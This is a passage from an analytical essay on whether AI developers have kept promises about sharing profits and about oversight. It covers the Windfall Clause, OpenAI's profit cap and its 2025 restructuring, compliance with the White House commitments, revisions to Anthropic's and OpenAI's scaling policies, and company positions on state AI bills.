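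Something similar could happen in a company if people simply did their usual jobs, without anyone deciding to break a promise. Investors might replace directors who earn them too little, the new directors might appoint a chief executive to improve returns, and she might ask her lawyers how little the promise requires. Staff who joined because of the promise might object, but many of them would own shares. The behaviour of newcomers in the Exclusion Game also suggests that people who had no part in an agreement may feel less bound by it.

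A company could plausibly drift from a promise in this way, but the experiments don't show how often that happens. They used small groups of strangers who had not promised the recipients anything. A company has a written record, employees who can resign or speak to journalists, and sometimes a charter that a court will enforce. Any of these could make a company more reliable than the individuals in it, who may each be tempted at different times.

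The outcome of delegation also depends on who chooses the agent. The agents in Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's study shared so little because their income depended on pleasing people who wanted to keep the money. A trustee whom investors can't dismiss would not face that pressure, and a trustee chosen by the people the promise was meant to benefit would have a reason to enforce it.

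## What AI developers promised about sharing gains, and what they did

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. An outside body could sue for the money, so the donation would not depend on whether later directors wanted to make it. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), partly with funding from OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made a related promise by capping its investors' returns.

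### How the Windfall Clause would work

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as annual profits of about 1 percent or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their sample schedule works like income tax brackets, with a higher rate on each additional portion of profit.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company donates |
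|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues were writing, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

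The small payments in the second bracket have a legal purpose. When the large payments come due, a company that has already paid 1 percent for some years will find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound.

Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. If a firm with a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion windfall pledges 20 percent of it, the expected cost is $2 billion when it signs, but it owes $200 billion if it wins. O'Keefe and colleagues get a lower figure because they also discount for delay. They consider a hypothetical firm with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, and put the cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015. They cut the value of a payment by a tenth for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion,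 still a small fraction of a single year's payment.

Signing becomes expensive as the company's prospects improve. If its chance of the $1 trillion rises to 50 percent, the expected cost of the same pledge is $100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn that "the clock is ticking". They add that if managers look after their shareholders, a firm's willingness to sign is some evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon.

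Their legal argument also depends on timing. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. Courts use 10 percent of taxable income as a rough guide. A windfall donation could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should look at the expected cost on the day the directors signed. They compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for a company worth about $100 million, but they were worth far less when Facebook issued them. By the same reasoning, the gift would be much harder to defend if directors waited until a windfall was close.

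Companies have made smaller promises of this kind and kept them. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it did so the next year. A company may also offer to share because it fears losing more. In 1946 Union Minière, a mining company that had made a fortune from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large payment for social welfare, partly to head off nationalisation. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

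### What developers knew when they promised

O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to settle the terms early, while circumstances are "calm", rather than after some people have become much richer and others resentful. People choose rules behind a veil of ignorance for a similar reason, but the veil here hides very little. Although a developer may not know which company will win, it knows it is a developer and not a member of the public.

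Suppose exactly one of five companies will get a $1 trillion windfall, each is equally likely to get it, and each has 10,000 owners. A pledge to share 20 percent of the windfall would cost each company an expected $40 billion. People who own no shares would never have to pay, and they would gain from every extra percentage point pledged. Someone behind a full veil, who could be any of the world's eight billion people, would have about one chance in 160,000 of being an owner. She would leave the owners enough money to give them a reason to build the technology and take risks, but she would have almost no selfish reason to leave them more.

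O'Keefe and colleagues based the sample schedule on terms that companies might accept, not on what that person would choose. The 1 percent rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20 percent rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. They also list what a company would get in return, including public goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government will seize its assets. A company that signed for these reasons would have made a sensible bargain, but we could infer little from its signature about how it would behave once it no longer needed goodwill.

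Developers also had some idea of their chances, as the students in Durante and colleagues' study did. The founders of a well-funded laboratory with leading researchers could not be sure of winning, but they had more reason to expect it than almost anyone else.

### When companies would gain by joining

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack argue that companies may have a selfish reason to sign a windfall clause, because it would make competition safer. They add the clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

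In the model, each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build very powerful AI if it ignored safety. Each company then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest company wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster happens, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a company minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the company doesn't mind, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for it as a disaster.

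When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's best level of safety is

safety = lead over the second company / e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Under a Windfall Clause, the winner donates part of the prize. Companies value donated money less than money they keep (in this example, 70 cents on the dollar), but the winner and losers value it equally. Donations therefore narrow the gap between winning and losing, which gives the leader less reason to cut corners.

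| Lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 | No clause | Winner donates 68% | Winner donates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Rival's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Both companies gain from either clause. The leader prefers the 68 percent version because it is just strong enough to remove the danger, while the rival prefers the full donation. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that finds itself ahead will want to weaken a strong early clause, but argue that it will still prefer the original clause to none. They conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw.

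That conclusion holds when the race is close. If the leader is ahead by 0.5 or more, it chooses complete safety without any clause and expects a payoff of 1, so a clause can only cost it money. The paper's main illustration has two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the lead is that large 56 percent of the time. If the companies have pledged everything and value each donated dollar at 70 cents, joining raises each one's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.70 behind the veil, before they know their capabilities, so both would sign. Once they know, the formulas imply that the leader is far enough ahead to prefer no clause in about two thirds of cases.

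The model also ends before the company is most tempted to break its promise. Once the winner has built its AI safely, it gains nothing more from the clause and only loses money by paying the donation. This is Gauthier's compliance problem with far more money involved. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company this powerful might be able to disrupt the courts, and they leave the problem of enforcing payment to others.

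### Enforcement and control of the money

O'Keefe and colleagues take this danger seriously, since a company that owes a windfall donation would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. They think a careful contract could close the obvious loopholes, for example by counting the profits of every subsidiary. To help the recipient enforce the contract, they suggest giving it part ownership of the company, making the company pay the recipient's legal costs, and giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would be of little use if the company could ignore a court's judgment.

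Investors might also prefer rivals that had not signed, which would put the more generous companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest donating shares and letting the company issue new shares with a first claim on its profits, so that new investors would not bear the cost. They still call the worry valid and say the project may not be worth pursuing if the bad incentives are unavoidable.

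The clause would share profits but leave the company in charge of the technology, and any shares the recipient held would carry no vote. Someone would also have to decide how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of the decision-makers, giving international bodies a role, or letting individuals challenge decisions in court. They also suggest giving companies some influence so that the companies will support the plan. They accept that a tax would often be more legitimate, but they prefer a contract mainly because a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, while a company can promise money to the whole world.

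No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, although signing looked cheap in 2020 and some of the companies had endorsed the goal. Leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook had endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for AI's prosperity to benefit all of humanity. Endorsing that principle cost them nothing because it set no percentage or date.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

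OpenAI went further than endorsing a principle by promising to limit what its investors and staff could earn. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, would benefit everyone. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said the company's first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit. It also said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we’d owe" to investors and staff, in which case nearly all the gains would go to the nonprofit.

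The cap was a promise to share gains, but it was also a retreat from OpenAI's earlier, stricter structure as a nonprofit, which had no shareholders to pay. OpenAI had a serious reason for the change, because without outside money there might have been no gains to share. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, still defended the arrangement in April 2023, saying in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that staying a nonprofit throughout would have been preferable in a sense, but that data centres cost too much. He said the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed to investors and staff.

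The cap was written into contracts. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came before their financial returns, and only board members without a stake in the company could vote on payouts. But the nonprofit that owned the profits above the cap also controlled the company. If its board agreed to change the terms, no one was in the position of the separate recipient required by the Windfall Clause, who could refuse.

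The limit also varied between investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated it with each one. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that it was in "single digits", apparently for new investments. According to press reports in 2023, the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment would become about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. OpenAI could have kept calling itself a capped-profit company while the cap became irrelevant to most investors.

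### How the cap ended

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would stop overseeing the business and focus on charitable work. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning against the plan, puts the stake reportedly offered to the nonprofit at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company.

OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states, who oversee charities, had the power to object. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In the same announcement, Altman told staff that OpenAI would drop the profit cap. He wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not when there were many great AGI companies.

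OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, these made up 26 percent of the company and were worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and other investors and staff held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake was 26 percent on that day, and it falls whenever the company issues new shares that the Foundation doesn't take up.

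Investors had a lot of influence over OpenAI because it needed their money. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not become a for-profit company. OpenAI also needed an agreement with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

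Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI, and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, cleared the deal more than a year after her review began, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Without the attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company, but they did not preserve the profit cap.

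### Whether the public lost by the change

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more than the old one would have if OpenAI is moderately successful, and less if it becomes extraordinarily profitable. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and staff to receive a total of $1 trillion, an invented figure, before everything else went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would then have received nothing from the first $1 trillion. This comparison leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's earlier stake, reportedly about 2 percent.

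| Total profits paid out over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the shares than under the cap until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and increasingly worse beyond that. The cap would have paid the public in the situation that the Windfall Clause addresses, where one company earns more than any company has before. The warrant restores some of that protection, but outsiders can't calculate how much because OpenAI hasn't published the warrant's full terms or the details of the old caps.

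The table also helps to assess Altman's reason. If many companies build AGI and compete on price, none of them may earn trillions, and a guaranteed 26 percent could be worth more than a claim on profits that never arrive. But the cap would then cost investors little, so their insistence on removing it suggests that they thought OpenAI might earn enough for the limit to matter. If the later investors really had single-digit caps, though, they could have reached those caps through ordinary commercial success, so their objection doesn't prove that they expected enormous profits.

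Critics disagree about how bad the exchange was. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi recalls that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had predicted far more value than any existing company had created, and argues that the nonprofit gave up its claim to most of it. He also doubts that the company will honour the warrant, given what happened to the nonprofit's earlier rights. Not For Private Gain is more measured, calling the change a loss for the public unless the shares and the warrant together are worth about as much as the nonprofit's old stake and its claim on profits above the cap, which it thinks unlikely. It also worries that a warrant that pays only after very fast growth gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

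In 2019, OpenAI publicly promised to limit its investors' returns. It has since given up that promise and removed the limit. "Theft" is still too strong a word for a deal that two state governments examined and that left the nonprofit with $130 billion in shares.

### Testing OpenAI's revision

OpenAI's record is mixed on the four questions about revised promises. It warned in 2019 that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", so it never presented the structure as permanent. But that warning is too vague to count as an exception stated in advance. Rivals already existed, and OpenAI could have written that the cap would lapse if several rivals reached a similar level, but it did not.

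The nonprofit's board approved the new terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. All but one of its directors would also sit on the company's board, where they would owe duties to the shareholders who gained from the change. The attorneys general were therefore an important check, since they held no shares and could go to court. Their decision not to object is better evidence that the terms were tolerable than the board's own vote, but it doesn't show that they found the terms fair.

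Most of the revisions favoured investors. The nonprofit admitted them, reportedly planned to raise the cap on their returns every year, tried to give up control of the company and finally removed the cap. The two exceptions were that later investors apparently accepted lower caps than the first ones and that the nonprofit's proposed stake grew between January and October 2025. A company that has to keep raising money will tend to revise its terms in investors' favour even if its directors are sincere, so the pattern shows that fundraising put pressure on the promise but does not show bad faith.

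Unlike the company in the earlier example, which abandoned its public fund, OpenAI did compensate the nonprofit. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that it is, in theory, the best-funded foundation in the United States. The Foundation gave no dates for spending the money when it announced the commitment. Its shares also provide no money to spend until it sells some or OpenAI pays dividends.

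OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but its account of what the mission requires has changed. In his letter of May 2025, Altman describes offering ChatGPT to the public as one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission that OpenAI can imagine. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's board chair (Taylor, 2025), likewise names the business as one means of advancing the mission. The 2019 promise was about who would get the profits, and customers who pay for a good product benefit from using it but do not receive a share of those profits. Altman may believe what he wrote, but participants in the bargaining experiments also sincerely held views about fairness that happened to suit them.

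### Anthropic's founders

Founders can also promise their own money. In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and said that all seven of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) estimates each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. Staff have also committed company shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026).

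By then the founders were barely behind a veil of ignorance, because they were already billionaires and could estimate what the pledge would cost them. In one way, this makes the pledge better evidence of their intentions than a promise made in a start-up's first year. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* also quotes Amodei criticising other rich people in the technology industry for their "cynical and nihilistic" attitude that philanthropy is fraudulent or useless. Having said this in public, he would be embarrassed to keep the money.

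Fear of embarrassment may be the main thing holding the founders to their pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that American courts often enforce a promise of money to a particular charity, especially if the charity has acted on it. The founders' general pledge names no charity, so it is hard to see who could sue. Founders who want to be held to their word can sign a contract through Founders Pledge, an organisation that binds technology entrepreneurs to give away part of what they make when they sell their shares, or they can give away the shares now. The disputed record of the Giving Pledge shows how hard it is to judge whether people have kept a promise that has no deadline.

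Even if the founders keep the pledge in full, it covers only their own holdings and does not commit Anthropic's outside investors to anything. The founders would also normally choose which causes to fund, whereas a tax or a public fund would leave that choice to voters.

### Public funds and taxes

Developers have also proposed that governments share the gains. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman suggested taxing companies and land to finance a public fund that would pay citizens. In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper that called for taxes on automated labour, a four-day week and a public fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would provide for every citizen, including people with no investments. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public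 wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by June the company had received more than 400 responses and was considering applications for research grants.

That month, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of concentrated wealth, to discuss giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies by placing their shares in a public wealth fund. At about the same time, Amodei wrote that the main problem would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" rather than encouraging growth.

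These proposals would reach much further than the founders' pledges or OpenAI's old cap. A tax applies to every company in a country, so no developer has to worry about paying while its rivals don't. People in the Exclusion Game mostly kept an agreement if they expected the others to keep it, so a developer might sincerely support a tax and still refuse to pay the same amount alone.

None of the proposals binds the company that made it. OpenAI owes nothing under a tax that no legislature has passed, and it can still oppose a bill to enact one. The Swedish lottery winners turned against particular taxes on wealth, and developers' support for sharing gains will face a similar test when a bill sets a tax rate.

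Making a proposal, like signing a Windfall Clause early, can also cost a company very little in expectation. If a tax would cost the company $10 billion a year and the company's endorsement raises the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point, the endorsement costs $100 million a year in expectation. In return, the company may win goodwill straight away and have more say over how the tax works.

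A developer that wanted to bind itself could put shares into an independent trust now, without waiting for a law, and instruct the trust to pass them to a public fund if a government creates one and to charities if none does. Rivals could sign similar agreements that take effect only when all of them have joined, which is how Bova and colleagues propose to introduce the Windfall Clause. The OpenAI Foundation's shares come closest to such a transfer, because the Foundation already owns them and the company can't take them back merely by reinterpreting its mission.

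## What AI developers promised about oversight, and what they did

AI developers have to keep promises about oversight sooner than promises to share enormous profits, which cost them nothing until the profits arrive. To keep its oversight promises, a company has to test, secure and report on each new model while its rivals are building theirs. Several years of developers' conduct can already be compared with what they promised.

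### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the files that make up a trained model (its weights), and publishing what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

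Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

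| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 percent. The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories were already doing more of what the commitments asked for. If so, some of the high scores reflect practices that companies had before they signed, and are weak evidence of whether a promise changes what a company does.

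Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio so that people can trace them | 92% |
| Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92 percent is flattering, because companies that made no images or audio received all four of the available points automatically. Four points is as many as Apple earned in total. Among the eight companies that did make images or audio, the average was 84 percent. On protecting weights, 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9 percent for this commitment, but with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7 percent, the average can't be higher than 21.)

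Companies tended to score well on commitments that already suited them. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which they also do to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, by giving a federal safety institute access to their models. But cost doesn't explain every score, since half the companies scored zero on rewards for finding flaws, which are cheap and work better when people know about them.

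A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description would help thieves. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The 53 percent therefore measures how much the public could confirm, and the public could not confirm much more because the White House had set up no way to monitor the companies. It isn't a compliance rate, so we can't compare it with the half of players who kept their agreement in the Exclusion Game.

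In September 2026, six AI companies signed a new accord with President Trump. It is also voluntary, and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wang and colleagues had recommended that any future commitments be specific and publicly verifiable. How much the accord's audits help the public verify compliance will depend on who conducts them and how much the auditors may publish.

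### Promises to pause

The White House commitments did not require anyone to stop building AI, but some developers had promised to stop under certain conditions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Of all the promises about oversight and restraint, this one came closest to a choice behind a veil, because in 2018 nobody knew who would be ahead. But it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and had the right values.

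In 2023 the companies wrote more detailed policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both describe levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs at each level. Both companies have since revised what they would do if the safeguards were not ready or if competitors were less careful.

| Policy | When the company would stop | If competitors do less |
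|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind | It might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state causing imminent catastrophe |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | It would not release a model above "medium" risk, or develop one further above "high" risk, after safeguards | No comparable exception |
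| Anthropic, October 2024 | It would pause training if it could not put the required security in place | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It would "halt further development" at the critical level until it had set suitable safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant | It would match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, but not promise to stop alone |

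Anthropic's first exception to its safety commitments applied only if a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe and Anthropic had consulted governments. A year later, a competitor reaching a dangerous capability without proper safeguards could be enough. By 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to stop development while others were ahead. OpenAI also loosened its commitments, but kept its promise to halt development at the critical level.

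Both companies attached conditions to these exceptions. Anthropic said in 2024 that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Observers could more easily check whether a company had made these announcements than whether the judgement behind them was sound.

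Anthropic justified the 2026 change by arguing that a responsible developer's decision to pause while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". One company's pause may reduce the overall risk only slightly. Suppose five companies each independently create a 2 percent chance of disaster in a year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8 percent, and it may fall less if that company's customers and researchers move to a more careless rival.

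However, each of the five companies could truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, even though the risk would disappear if they all stopped. These clauses are a written form of the conditional compliance seen in the Exclusion Game. The companies have a better excuse than those players, because a company that stops alone can lose its customers, while the players lost nothing when another active player took the maximum.

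Anthropic's change does rather badly on the four questions about revised promises. Its 2023 policy made an exception for emergencies but not for ordinary competition, although OpenAI and Google were already strong rivals. Anthropic also decides whether it leads the race and how large the risk is, much as OpenAI's nonprofit could agree to remove the profit cap. The exceptions concerning competitors have also moved towards letting the company continue.

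But some of Anthropic's other decisions under the policy count in its favour. In May 2025, it applied stricter security and misuse protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger level. However, it had just narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In October 2025, it published a trial assessment of the risk from its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the assessment as practice for obligations that the policy might later contain, and the 2026 policy made such reports a regular duty. Anthropic replaced a firm promise to stop with more disclosure, which is useful to the public but makes up for the lost promise only if somebody can act on what the company discloses.

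Anthropic has kept changing the policy since then. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Some revision is reasonable, because nobody in 2023 knew how to measure these dangers well. But frequent changes make it harder to tell whether a model passed a test only because the company changed it.

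### An offer to stop if everyone does

By the summer of 2026, many people building AI wanted a way to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which Adam and Eve both break their agreement.

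Anthropic also proposed a way for the world to slow or pause AI. It said the other leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call to slow down was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

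It is hard to tell from the offer alone who is right. A company that wants to stop, but not alone, will offer to stop if everyone does, and so will a company that doesn't expect the others ever to agree. The two would behave differently only if an agreement became feasible, or if someone asked them to pay for the tools it would require.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but made the limits on pace conditional on coordination. This division is sensible because a company can let in evaluators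 without falling far behind, and without them no rival could trust its word that it had slowed down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a general pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because of the benefits it could bring. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a new promise to stop alone, but it depends only on Anthropic's own beliefs. The experiments on self-serving bias give a reason to worry about a condition that a company judges for itself.

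### Calls for regulation and positions on bills

A law that binds every developer removes the worry about rivals, at least within one country. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Two years later, when a senator asked about requiring government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He may have changed his mind about how well such an agency would work, but OpenAI had also become a much larger business with more to lose from a delay.

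The states have offered a more detailed test, because legislators there wrote bills that would have cost the companies something.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demands | Safety plans, outside audits, a way to shut models down, liability for severe harm | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
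| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged the benefits likely to exceed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed | Raised concerns during the debate, supported it after signing |
| OpenAI | Opposed it, preferring federal rules | Did not endorse it, asked that federal or European compliance count instead | Supported it after signing, while asking for federal rules |
| Outcome | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | The governor signed it in September 2025 | The governor signed it in December 2025, with changes |

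SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest oversight burden. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed new regulator and to bar the state from suing over inadequate safety practices before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety rules, and that companies should be free to work out the best methods while remaining liable for disasters. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. A company could sincerely prefer liability to inspection, but the preference was also convenient, because a company pays for inspection every year and for liability only if something goes wrong.

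OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate the most powerful models. A single federal law would be simpler to follow and would reach companies outside California. But Congress was not close to passing a strong law, so OpenAI could make this argument with little risk of facing one. The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had put as much effort into getting a strong federal law as it put into opposing the state bill.

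Both companies were more willing to support bills that required them to publish what they already wrote for themselves. SB 53 and the RAISE Act still matter, because a company can be fined for dropping a legal duty but only criticized for dropping a voluntary policy. But a company's support for these bills is weak evidence that it would accept a law that let someone else stop it.

Anthropic has since asked for more than these laws contain. Its proposals in Amodei's November 2026 essay include mandatory testing by the government or government-licensed organisations, and government power to block dangerous models before release and during training. Amodei also argues that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

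A month earlier, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic had leaked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". A draft isn't a final position, and the critics may have persuaded Anthropic to change its mind. But the leak shows why a developer's general call for regulation doesn't reliably indicate what law the developer would write.

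Political spending is somewhat better evidence than endorsements, because it costs money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Even this spending does not settle the motives, because Brockman's donations were personal and a rich company may welcome safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In his September essay Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage.

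### A refusal that cost Anthropic government work

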